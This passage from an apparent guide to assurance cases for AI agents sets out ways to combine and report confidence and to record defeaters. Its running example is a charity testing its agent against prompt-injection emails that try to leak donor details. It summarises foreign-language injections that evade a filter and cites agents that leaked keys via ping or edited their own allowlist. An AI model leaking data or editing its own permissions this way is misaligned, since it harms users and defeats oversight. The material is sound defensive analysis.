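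Karim and colleagues warn that overlapping controls must be modelled together, or the score will count the same protection twice. The warehouse robot in their example scores about 2.6 million, which is not an amount of money or a number of injuries. Such scores can help a firm compare designs but can't support a claim about how often an agent will cause harm.

### Writing a claim about several layers

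An author who wants to claim a joint miss rate can get one fairly cheaply:

1. Run every layer on the same harmful actions, including those that an earlier layer would have blocked. Ordinary logs often leave these out, because later layers never see them. Record which model version answered each time.
2. Count the actions that no layer stopped, and report the joint miss rate with its interval. For Haiku and Opus, this is 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 7.4%. Run the layers on harmless actions too, because each one adds false alarms.
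3. If the claim covers attackers, have testers attack the assembled system.
4. Without joint data, claim only the miss rate of the best single layer. For the rules and Opus, that would be 10.5% instead of 1.4%. Even this is safe only if the layers do nothing except block or pass actions and the tests resemble real use. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a stack that also altered prompts let through slightly more attacks than its best member alone.
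5. Say who handles escalations, how many they receive and what share of the harmful ones they wrongly approve.

A firm that used Yang's rules and GPT-5.5 might write the following (the figure for staff is invented):

> Our rules and our AI judge blocked 550 of 560 harmful test actions, sent 8 to staff and let 2 through. In a separate test, staff wrongly approved half of the harmful actions they received, so we expect about 1.1% of harmful actions to get through. If staff approved everything, the figure would be 1.8%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 3.3%. These figures assume that real actions resemble the test actions. They do not cover an attacker who adapts to our defences.

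## Expressing confidence in the whole argument

After testing, the charity's author was 78% confident that at most 1 in 100 attack emails would work. That figure covers only the step from the test results to the failure rate. The argument also needs the leak-checking program to have caught any leaks, the charity to be running the version that the testers attacked, and the test emails to resemble real attacks. Suppose the author is 95%, 98% and 85% confident of these, judging each part on the assumption that the others hold. (These three figures are invented.) Confidence in the whole argument is then

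$$0.78 \times 0.95 \times 0.98 \times 0.85 \approx 62\%$$

More testing of the same kind could not raise the total above 79%, because even if it made the author certain about the step from results to rate, the other three parts would still be uncertain.

### Two rules for combining confidence

The calculation above is the product rule. The more cautious sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubt in each part and subtracts the total from 1. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the confidence levels in the $n$ parts, the rules are

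$$C_{\text{product}} = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n, \qquad C_{\text{doubts}} = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - c_i)$$

The charity's doubts are 22%, 5%, 2% and 15%, which add up to 44%, so the second rule gives 56%.

Multiplying the confidences in the parts is right if the parts are independent, or if the author judged each one assuming the others hold. Adding the doubts needs neither condition, because it covers the worst case, in which no two doubts overlap. Barrett and colleagues list independence as one of this rule's assumptions, but the bound holds without it. Both rules give the confidence that every part is true, but the top claim may be true even if a part is false. For example, the charity might be running a newer version that resists attacks just as well.

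Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a fragment they had developed from a published safety case on cyber misuse. Its main claim is that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer has to spot the attack through monitoring within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and switch the model off within one more. Each of these three subclaims depends on a piece of evidence and on a side-claim that the evidence applies. The seventh component is the claim that the three steps follow each other without delay.

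With made-up confidence levels between 60% and 90%, the product came to 17% and the sum of doubts fell below zero. Barrett and colleagues then worked out the level $c$ that every component would need for 95% confidence overall:

$$c^7 = 0.95 \Rightarrow c \approx 99.27\%, \qquad 7c - 6 = 0.95 \Rightarrow c \approx 99.29\%$$

Few people could be 99.3% confident that executives would switch off a profitable product on schedule, and this argument is only a small fragment of a full case. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published cases with an average of 110 pieces of evidence each. Under the product rule, 95% confidence in a case of that size would require about 99.95% confidence in every piece.

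Barrett and colleagues caution that their result assumes an argument whose parts are independent and must all hold. In practice, the same budget and team might determine how well all three steps go. Two different kinds of evidence for the same subclaim would raise confidence, but neither rule allows for that.

A more basic problem is that both rules penalise thoroughness. If the charity's author deletes the part about which version is running, the score rises from 62% to 63% under the product rule and from 56% to 58% under the sum-of-doubts rule, even though the case is now worse.

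### Assurance 2.0

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method that deals with this problem by checking the logic before calculating anything. Assurance 2.0 has four parts: logical soundness, probabilistic valuation, a search for doubts, and an assessment of the risks that remain.

An argument is sound only if its subclaims guarantee the claim above them. If they merely suggest it, the author has to find what is missing and add it as a side-claim. The charity's shortened case fails this check because results for one version don't guarantee anything about another, so it gets no score. Bloomfield and Rushby also separate "something measured" (none of the 300 test emails caused a leak) from "something useful" (at most 1 in 100 emails will), and the author has to justify inferring the second from the first.

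Evidence also has to carry enough weight. An author may be confident in a claim mainly because they believed it beforehand, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measuring how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite. One measure, which Good and Turing used in wartime codebreaking, is the logarithm of

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

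The charity had the equivalent of 55 independent clean tests. On the cautious assumptions behind the 78%, the agent fails 1 time in 500 if the claim is true and just over 1 time in 100 if it is false. The clean results are then about 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false ($0.998^{55}/0.99^{55}$). This is weak evidence, and most of the 78% comes from the author's 70% confidence before testing. Bloomfield and Rushby set no general threshold for how much weight the evidence must have.

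Only a sound case gets a probabilistic valuation, which uses the product or the sum of doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute numbers have little significance, and they use the numbers to compare arguments and find weak spots. They also let whoever writes the case adjust a number by hand, for instance when several small, well-justified steps replace one large leap.

The search for doubts, or defeaters, happens alongside this work. Whatever the score, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects and every claim above it unsupported.

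Some doubts will remain, and the author has to show that each one's likelihood and worst consequences, taken together, fall below an agreed threshold. Minor doubts can add up, so ten of a kind might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. Barrett and colleagues faced a harder problem with their fragment, which relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack. They assumed that the remaining doubt was whether monitoring would detect such an attack within a day, but the damage from a delay is hard to estimate when nobody can yet describe the attack.

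### Can a case for a fallible defence be indefeasible?

Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have considered and answered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Known doubts may remain if the authors are confident that these wouldn't change the decision.

The claim "the classifier stops injected instructions" can't meet this standard, because the classifier sometimes misses them. The author can instead put the failure rate inside the claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. A single miss doesn't refute the claim "the classifier misses at most 5% of attacks like these". The remaining doubts are about the evidence: whether the tests were independent, whether the grader caught every failure, and whether real inputs resemble the test inputs.

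An author might settle doubts about an agent's honest mistakes by testing it on a large random sample of real tasks. Doubts about attacks are harder to settle, because somebody may publish a better method next week. The author can exclude new methods from the claim, but the firm may still receive emails that use them. The claim might then be indefeasible even though a new attack could still overturn the decision to deploy.

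An enforced limit can fix this. The shop's refund agent, for example, has a $2,000 daily cap as well as a classifier. If the owner would accept losing $2,000 every day, nothing anyone discovers about the classifier could change the decision to use the agent. Only the argument for the cap has to be indefeasible, and the cap is a short program that engineers can fully understand. If the owner could accept losing only $400 a day, the cap would not be enough, and the decision would depend on the classifier.

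### Numbers without a track record

A weather forecaster's "95%" is based on a record of past forecasts. Nobody has comparable records for arguments about AI agents, so the charity's 85% for "the test emails resemble real attacks" is only one person's opinion.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make such opinions more repeatable with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise. Their experts were 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. On 100 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched the actual frequency of events more closely than the site's own forecasts did.

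The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight doubts about the cyber-misuse case would prove justified. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The panel gave 19% to the eighth doubt, which was that a model would scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten repeats, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

This shows the method is repeatable, but a model with a blind spot would give the same wrong answer every time. Fifty copies of one model are also much less informative than fifty experts. The Metaculus result is some evidence of accuracy, but those questions had clear yes-or-no outcomes. It's much less clear what would settle whether "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure", to which the panel gave 66%. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts. Their seven-component calculation used hypothetical values, not the panel's.

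A firm could start building its own record with little extra work. Before each round of testing, the author would write down how likely the agent is to pass. After twenty or thirty rounds, the firm could see how often the agent passes when that author says 85%.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of claims and the probabilistic links between them. Unlike the two simple rules, it can represent parts that depend on each other.

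Suppose the charity has two lines of support for its claim, its own tests and the records of other charities, and either would be enough. Both relied on the same leak-checking program, and the author is 90% confident that this program works. If it works, each line has a 95% chance of being sound; if not, each has a 20% chance. Each line considered alone is therefore 87.5% likely to be sound. An author who treated the lines as independent would calculate

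$$1 - 0.125^2 \approx 98.4\%$$

The network includes the shared program, and gives

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.05^2) + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.8^2) \approx 93.4\%$$

The doubt is 6.6% instead of 1.6% because the first calculation counted the same evidence twice. If the claim had needed both lines, accounting for the shared evidence would have raised confidence instead, from 77% when the separate figures are multiplied to 82% in the network.

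The network helps only if the author notices the shared program and includes it. It also needs more numbers. In the version that Diemert and Weber describe, each reasoning step needs a weight for every subclaim, a choice between "all needed" and "any will do", and an allowance for causes that the argument leaves out. They estimate that this takes 14 hours for a case with about 350 elements. The estimate assumes five minutes for each piece of evidence and 30 seconds for every other decision, times they chose by intuition. Five minutes is rarely long enough to check a number.

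### Belief functions

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster-Shafer theory keeps these apart by dividing confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a related system called subjective logic. With $r$ observations in favour of a claim and $s$ against it, they usually set

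$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Suppose the charity is choosing between two leak checkers, and the claim is that a checker will judge the next email correctly.

| Trial result | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A: 8 right out of 8 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Checker B: 80 right out of 100 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

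The belief in checker A is almost the same as in checker B, but the charity should test A further and repair or replace B. Splitting the uncertainty evenly to get a single probability would give 90% for A and 79% for B, which would hide how little anyone knows about A.

These values can also be carried up through an argument to its top claim. In one example from Herd and colleagues, three pieces of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gave the top claim a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. They warn that several of their operators assume the evidence comes from separate sources, which is often false when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model, so this method can also count the same evidence twice.

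### A separate confidence argument

Another approach does without numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe a method by Hawkins and colleagues that splits a case in two. The main argument says why the system is safe, and a confidence argument says why readers should believe each link in it. The confidence argument can list assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that limit confidence. The charity's list might begin like this:

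| Link in the main argument | Assurance deficit | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| From 300 clean results to a failure rate | The testers used 30 ideas ten times each | Tests based on 300 different ideas |
| From "no leak found" to "no leak" | The checker caught all 20 planted leaks, but could still miss up to 14% | More planted leaks, of more kinds |
| From test attacks to real ones | No tester rewrote a failed email and tried again | Testers who adapt to the agent's replies |

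The charity can see from each row what to do next, which it couldn't from a score of 62%. But somebody still has to judge which gap matters most and whether the case is good enough, because the table doesn't show either.

### Do the quantitative methods work?

In 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in an argument. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or similar reasoning, and two used other approaches. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway altered the methods' original examples and found that every method could give implausible results. They also found that proponents usually illustrated a method with examples instead of testing it in experiments or against historical records. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis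 for fielding a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods went wrong because they tried to measure confidence and check the logic at the same time. Assurance 2.0 checks the logic separately, so they expect it to avoid the problem. The explanation is reasonable, and the charity's deleted version check shows how it could work. But they had not run their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples when they wrote this, so it is still a conjecture.

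Their fallback position, that the numbers are useful for comparisons, also needs care. Suppose one argument reaches a claim in one large leap and another reaches it in five careful steps. The product rule may well favour the leap unless somebody adjusts the result by hand, and then the comparison depends on the adjustment. It is safer to compare two versions of one argument that share the same structure.

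Practitioners mostly avoid these calculations. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases:

- All 19 used review by colleagues or independent experts.
- 12 used defeaters.
- 9 used checklists.
- 2 had used a quantitative method on a real system.

Thirteen people had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and only one had a positive opinion. That person used Bayesian methods and found that experts give more useful answers when they react to a starting estimate, even an arbitrary one. Others doubted that the results were trustworthy, or didn't know how to use them, for example whether a score of 0.82 is enough to deploy. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people outside the field may trust it.

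Diemert and colleagues recruited from their own professional networks, and most of the interviewees' experience was in safety, so people who work on AI agents may do things differently. The interviews show which methods people use but not whether those methods work. One interviewee thought the field relied too heavily on peer review, which all the interviewees used.

### One weak part

A single score can hide a weak part. If an argument needs seven parts, and the author is 99% confident in six of them and 50% confident in the other, the average is 92% but the product is 47%. Authors should therefore never average their confidence in parts that must all hold.

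Even the product loses information. A score of 70% could come from seven parts at 95% each, which would all need small improvements, or from six at 100% and one at 70%, which alone would need a major repair.

Methods that allow alternative support can completely hide a branch with no evidence. In the example from Herd and colleagues, one claim has no evidence, but another claim supports the same conclusion, so the top claim still reaches a belief of 0.86 when the author fully believes all the evidence. The calculation is sensible, but nobody could tell from the 0.86 that part of the argument was missing.

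### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a firm says that its agent has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the customer database this year. The figure is correct only if the argument for it is correct. The argument might contain a mistake like the one in Yin's email check, which never ran because it looked for the wrong field name.

Let $c$ be the confidence that the argument is right, $R_{\text{stated}}$ the risk if it is, and $R_{\text{wrong}}$ the risk if it isn't. The overall risk is

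$$R = c \times R_{\text{stated}} + (1-c) \times R_{\text{wrong}}$$

If the firm is 99% confident in its argument, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong, the results are:

| Stated risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 920 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |

The second term sets a floor of 1 in 10,000, so reducing the stated risk from one in a million to one in a billion makes almost no difference to the real risk. For a claim like the charity's 1 in 100, the problem is doubt about whether the claim is true, rather than a hidden floor.

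According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the rules for aircraft seem to assume that a faulty system will fail, which sets $R_{\text{wrong}}$ to 1. On that assumption, engineers aiming for one failure in a billion would need 99.9999999% confidence that there are no critical faults, which they call completely implausible. They suggest that engineers first justify only a few months of service with a small fleet, then use that record to justify the next few months with a larger one. A firm could similarly start an agent on a few low-stakes tasks, though a clean record would be weak evidence of how the agent would fare against attackers who haven't yet targeted it.

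The firm can also lower the floor directly by storing nightly copies of the database where the agent can't reach them. This would reduce the damage even if the whole argument about the agent were wrong. A second argument that relies on different assumptions would help too, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* mentions combining alternative arguments for this reason.

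### What to report

Barrett and colleagues advise giving executives a chart that rates the evidence, the argument, the level of expert agreement and the calculated confidence separately. They also advise stating the chance that things go wrong, because people take more risks when they hear "90% safe" than when they hear "10% unsafe".

For most cases, a short statement that gives a range, its main causes and the largest open doubt will be more useful than a single score. The charity's range depends on how much credit a reviewer gives to other charities' records and which of the two rules the author uses to combine the parts of the argument. A reviewer who gives those records less credit would put the first part at 61% instead of 78%.

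| Confidence in the step from tests to rate | Sum of doubts | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 39% | 48% |
| 78% | 56% | 62% |

The author might then write:

> There is roughly a 40% to 60% chance that we have not met our target of at most 1 successful attack in 100. The range depends mostly on how much we trust other charities' records. Using 300 different attack ideas would narrow it most. Our largest open doubt is that no tester rewrote a failed email and tried again, and we have not allowed for this in the range.

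The charity's original claim gave 80% confidence, so the trustees should see this statement before they rely on that figure.

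## Finding and recording defeaters

The charity's statement to its trustees ends with an open doubt, because no tester rewrote a failed email and tried again. The author happened to think of this defeater, but other people might have found more. An honest case needs a reliable way to look for defeaters and a record of what happened to each one.

### Three things to doubt

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts defeaters by what they attack. Its example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater shows that the claim is wrong, as when Tweety turns out to be a penguin. An undermining defeater shows that the evidence is wrong, as when Tweety is really a bat. An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence true but means it no longer settles the claim, as when Tweety is a chick of a species that flies.

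The charity claims that at most 1 in 100 attack emails will make its agent reveal another donor's details. Each kind of defeater might turn up there too:

| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Outsiders send 200 attack emails and 15 of them work |
| Undermining | The evidence | The leak checker looks for surnames, so it missed a reply about "the widow on Mill Lane" |
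| Undercutting | The inference | Every test email was in English, but an attacker can write in any language |

Because the charity's claim is about a rate, one successful attack is not enough to rebut it. Undercutting defeaters are the easiest to overlook, because every statement in the argument may be true. For example, it is true that the testers sent 300 emails and that none of them worked.

### Where the idea comes from

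Rushby's *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?* starts with an example that Bertrand Russell gave in 1912. Alice looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly believes that it is two o'clock. She has a reason for her belief, but she is right only by luck. Gettier published similar examples in 1963, and philosophers have argued ever since about what makes a justification good enough. One answer is that it must be indefeasible, meaning that no new information would change the belief. Assurance 2.0 sets this standard for a finished case. Rushby calls any new information that would change a justified belief a defeater. Alice's defeater is the news that the clock has stopped. If a firm tests its agent only in English and correctly concludes that the agent is safe, the firm may also be right only by luck.

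*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) traces the method of removing doubts one at a time to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied this method to software. Engineers now call it eliminative argumentation, and they use it by listing the ways a claim could be false and then trying to rule each one out.

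On this view, a passed test counts as evidence only if the author can name the doubt it removes. The charity's 300 clean results partly remove the doubt about whether the agent resists ordinary English injections, but not the doubt about Welsh ones.

New evidence also raises new doubts. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, supported in part by a design review that found no ambiguities. The review helps only if the reviewers did their work properly and the engineers haven't changed the design since. There is always another doubt to raise, so Goodenough and colleagues stop when no further doubt seems credible. Someone reviewing the argument may want to dispute that judgement.

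### Why counting doubts is misleading

Goodenough and colleagues summarise the keypad argument as 4|6, read "four out of six", which means the author has identified six specific doubts and removed four. The remaining two are that the people in the user trials may have been untypical and that the conditions of use may have been untypical. Goodenough and colleagues warn that 4|6 is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true.

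Many readers will treat the count as a fraction anyway. Suppose the charity's author has listed five doubts and resolved two, which gives 2|5. The author then adds fifteen easy ones, such as "the testers may have written down the wrong date", and resolves each in a minute. The count is now 17|20, but the three hard doubts are still unresolved. Splitting a resolved doubt into four smaller ones would improve the count in the same way.

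Goodenough and colleagues say that the second number is "not so interesting" and that people should look at the doubts that remain. But the number of remaining doubts is also a poor guide, because one fatal doubt matters more than three trivial ones. An author should therefore name the doubts: "We have not resolved three doubts, and the most serious is that no tester adapted to the agent's replies."

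*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger called defeater hacking, in which people writing a case leave out, misclassify or selectively include defeaters to make the case look stronger than it is. No count can reveal this, because a doubt that nobody wrote down isn't in either number.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a doubt should increase confidence or only restore it to what it was before anyone raised the doubt. The answer probably depends on what the argument's author had already allowed for. The charity's author was 85% confident that the test emails resembled real attacks, and left the other 15% for differences nobody had named. Ruling out one of those differences should raise that confidence slightly above 85%.

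### Looking for defeaters

Gohar and Hunter (2025) observe in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* that people search for defeaters without a fixed structure. They sorted defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories as a first step towards such a structure.

The cheapest place to start is the argument itself. At each step, the author supposes that everything below it is true and asks how the statement above it could still be false. For the charity, this might go as follows:

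- The checker found no leak. Could there have been one? Yes, if the agent described a donor without naming them.
- None of the 300 emails caused a leak. Could more than 1 in 100 such emails work? Yes, because the testers used only 30 ideas.
- At most 1 in 100 such emails works. Could real attacks do better? Yes, if they are in another language or if the attacker rewrites them.
- The testers examined version 14. Could the charity be running something else? Yes, if the supplier has changed the underlying model and kept the version number.

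Software can do part of this work. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) describe each statement in a case as an object that has a property in some environment, then translate the whole case into rules for a logic program to check. To illustrate the kinds of gap they want to find, they use a case for letting a student called Tim drive a teenager to a football game. One subclaim is that Tim has never had an accident, but a testimonial mentions a minor one, and nothing in the case covers the condition of his car. A program like this could detect that the charity's claim covers "emails" while its tests cover only "emails in English". But somebody would have to write "in English" in the description of the tests, and anyone who did that would probably have noticed the problem already.

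Firms usually hire a red team to attack the system, but it can also attack the argument. A red team told to "make the agent reveal a donor's address" may produce a leak. If it is told instead to "find a reason why 300 clean results don't mean what we think", it could notice that the tests were only in English before anyone sends an email. Barrett and colleagues suggest a pre-mortem, in which the team imagines that the case has turned out to be wrong and looks for the most likely reason. They also provide a checklist of common faults, such as a term that changes its meaning partway through the argument. For example, "attack email" might mean "an email our testers wrote" at the bottom of the argument and "any email from an attacker" at the top.

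BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking engineers to argue that their own system is unsafe. People tend to look for evidence that supports whatever they are arguing, so this task leads the engineers to look for evidence that the system is unsafe.

Incident records are valuable because they contain doubts that have already proved justified somewhere. Claude Code leaked keys through the `ping` command, which ran without approval, so every firm with a list of approved commands should ask which commands on it can send data out. Amp could edit the settings file that held its own list, so firms should also ask whether their agent can do the same. These records cover only failures that somebody noticed and was willing to publish, so they are a poor guide to how common each failure is.

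People who build a system also want a particular answer, which is a good reason to involve others. Barrett and colleagues propose three rounds of challenge, first by the team, then by colleagues who didn't work on the case, and finally by outsiders, with the case revised after each round. They compare this to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution are supposed to correct each other. In their example, an outside review of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

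That is one anecdote, and the comparison with a trial holds only if the challengers have a prosecutor's independence and access to evidence. An outsider who sees a ten-page summary and hopes the developer will hire them again has much less of both. Rushby suspects that assurance cases written from scratch for a single system are unreliable because too few people have challenged them. He would prefer cases that build on standards or argument patterns many people have already examined.

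### Defeaters written by language models

A language model can produce a hundred defeaters in a few minutes. Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 write defeaters for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers scored 172 of the defeaters on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Each point scored 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

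Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed these marks. For the reasons why a flaw mattered, each reviewer gave a 2 to between 67% and 73% of the defeaters in each case. That sounds encouraging, but the reviewers often disagreed about which ones deserved it. Rohlinger and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

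Here $p_o$ is how often the reviewers agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how many of each mark they gave. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The six values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. In the worst comparison, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, compared with about 57% expected by chance.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the marking and tested it on defeaters that had divided the reviewers. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. The score seems to count a mark as correct if it matched either reviewer, which is a very easy test. Neither reviewer gave any of these defeaters a 0 for what the flaw was or why it mattered, so wherever they disagreed on either point, one had given a 1 and the other a 2, and either mark would count as correct. Compared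 with one reviewer at a time, the same program scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

The marks also reflect how well GPT-4 expressed each doubt, and a well-expressed doubt may still be wrong. Rohlinger and colleagues cite a further objection, from Graydon, that this line of work redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in reasoning. An author needs to list both the ways the system can fail, such as the filter crashing, and the ways the argument can fail, such as the filter having been tested only in English.

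GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well write better defeaters. The reviewers' disagreement is a problem with human judgement that a better model won't remove. For now, generated defeaters are most useful as suggestions. A person should decide which are credible before they go into the case, especially if anyone is still counting how many the author has resolved.

### Defeater Cards

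Once a team has found a defeater, it needs somewhere to put it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, most of them on assurance cases and some on neighbouring subjects such as AI audits, to find out what a good record should contain. They arrived at 16 criteria in five groups:

| Group | Number of criteria | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 3 | How somebody found the defeater, what prompted it, and in which version of the system |
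| Auditability | 2 | Who contributed, with what expertise, and what each of them added |
| Justification and scope | 5 | Why it matters, what it assumes, how severe it is, and where it applies |
| Mitigation | 4 | What the team did, how well that works, what risk remains, and when to look again |
| Debate | 2 | The objections and replies, and how the team reached its decision |

The card has six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. "What" covers the part of the argument under attack, and "how" covers the response. The top of the card gives its number, type, version, date and status.

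The questions are useful because answering them requires people to be specific. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." One of their own cards gives a better example, challenging the claim that a drone reliably detects all nearby aircraft by combining several sensors. The argument depended on extra sensors making detection more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors can make errors worse. In two of eight test flights, the drone was late to take evasive action.

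There is little evidence that the cards help. Gohar and colleagues applied them to two systems, the drone and a circuit made of DNA, published twelve more cards for others to copy, and left user studies to future work. Nobody has yet compared a team that uses the cards with one that keeps its doubts in a spreadsheet, so the layout is a sensible checklist whose benefit has not been measured. The template also has no field for an owner (the person who must act if the doubt gets worse) or for changes to the claim.

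### When a fix only shrinks the doubt

Some fixes remove a doubt completely, while others only reduce it. One of Yin's checks never ran because it looked for the wrong field name. Once a programmer corrects the name and confirms that the check runs, that doubt is gone. Retraining a filter on Welsh may lower the share of Welsh attacks it misses from 20% to 3%, but some doubt remains.

The cards have three suggested status values, "open", "mitigated" and "residual", and "mitigated" can hide the weaknesses that remain. The card for the DNA circuit is marked "mitigated", but further down it says that the circuit is still sensitive to temperature and ageing chemicals, and that timing errors may build up when several circuits work together. The defeater challenges the claim that the circuit "reliably" records the order of events, yet the card contains no proposal to change that word.

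Four status values would suit AI agents better:

| Status | When to use it | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has settled the doubt, or it has proved right and nobody has dealt with it | It has no support for now |
| Refuted | Evidence shows that the doubt is wrong, or a fix has removed it | It stays as it is |
| Reduced | A control has made the failure rarer, and tests have measured what remains | Its wording or its failure rate must change |
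| Accepted | Nobody can refute or measure the doubt, and a named person accepts it for a stated reason | It stays as it is, with the doubt written beside it |

A defeater marked "reduced" stays open until the claim accounts for the remaining risk. For example, if tests show that 2% of foreign-language attacks still work, the author can't keep a claim of "at most 1 in 100" for attacks in any language, and has to raise the rate or narrow the claim.

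This is close to Assurance 2.0, where an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported. A defeater that proves right has the same effect until the author changes the argument or the system. Bloomfield and colleagues deliberately say "unsupported" and not "false". For example, nobody may have tested the agent in Welsh, but it may still resist attacks in Welsh.

The main example is an electric light. The bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, so the author concludes that the light is OK. A defeater is the doubt that any of the three could fail next week. This doubt is fair, so the author rewrites the claim to specify how long the light should last, perhaps with a probability. A reduced defeater leads to the same kind of rewriting, and its label records the reason.

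The two approaches treat accepted doubts differently. Once an author using Assurance 2.0 accepts a defeater as a residual risk, the logic treats it as false, and the claims above it can be evaluated as true with no sign of the doubt. That is reasonable when a case has a few minor doubts, but a case for an AI agent may have a dozen, some of them serious, such as whether the agent recognises tests. Writing these doubts beside the top claim makes them much harder to miss.

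Under a strict rule, one open doubt leaves the whole case without support, so an author with a deadline has a reason not to write it down. Firms can reduce this temptation by letting anyone add a defeater and not letting the case's author close one alone.

### One complete record

In this invented example, an outside reviewer notices that the charity's 300 test emails are all in English. The charity investigates, adds a control and fills in the record below. The record follows the order of a Defeater Card, with added lines for the owner and the change to the claim.

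| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number, date, status | D7, 7 December 2026, reduced |
| What: claim attacked | "At most 1 in 100 attack emails will make the agent reveal another donor's details." The doubt concerns the step from test emails to real ones. |
| What: the doubt | The supplier and our testers tried the injection filter only on English text. Instructions in other languages may get past it. |
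| What: source | An outside reviewer read the test emails. Our testers then sent 40 attacks in Welsh and Polish, and 9 worked. |
| Why: severity | High. Each success permanently exposes a donor's name, address and giving history, and an attacker can change language at no cost. |
| Who | The reviewer is a security consultant. Two testers did the follow-up work, using machine translation for most languages. |
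| When and where | Any email to version 14 that is wholly or partly in another language |
| How: mitigation | A language detector now sends emails that aren't in English to staff. About 6% of genuine emails wait longer for a reply. |
| How: remaining rate | We sent 200 new attacks in ten languages, each based on a different idea, and 4 worked. That is 2%, or at most 4.5% with 95% confidence. |
| Change to the claim | "At most 1 in 100" becomes "at most 1 in 20". |
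| Owner | The head of donor services, who can switch the agent off |
| Review trigger | 5 January 2027, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or filter, or if any foreign-language email causes a leak |
| Dissent | One tester thinks the true rate is above 1 in 20, because nobody rewrote the failed emails, and wants staff to approve every reply. The owner disagrees for now. See D4, which is still open. |

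Limiting the claim to emails in English would be honest only if emails in other languages could not reach the agent, but the language detector lets some through. Quoting an average over all languages would also be misleading, because an attacker can choose the language that works best.

The original tests also support the weaker claim better. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of an idea, the 300 English emails justify about 94% confidence in "at most 1 in 20", compared with 42% for the old claim. But the trustees may find the weaker claim harder to accept, because at a rate of 1 in 20, someone who sends 20 attack emails has about a 64% chance of getting at least one donor's details.

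The dissent is recorded because it may turn out to be right. If somebody later shows that rewritten emails work far more often, the charity can see that it was warned, by whom, and why the owner went ahead.

### Which defeater to tackle first

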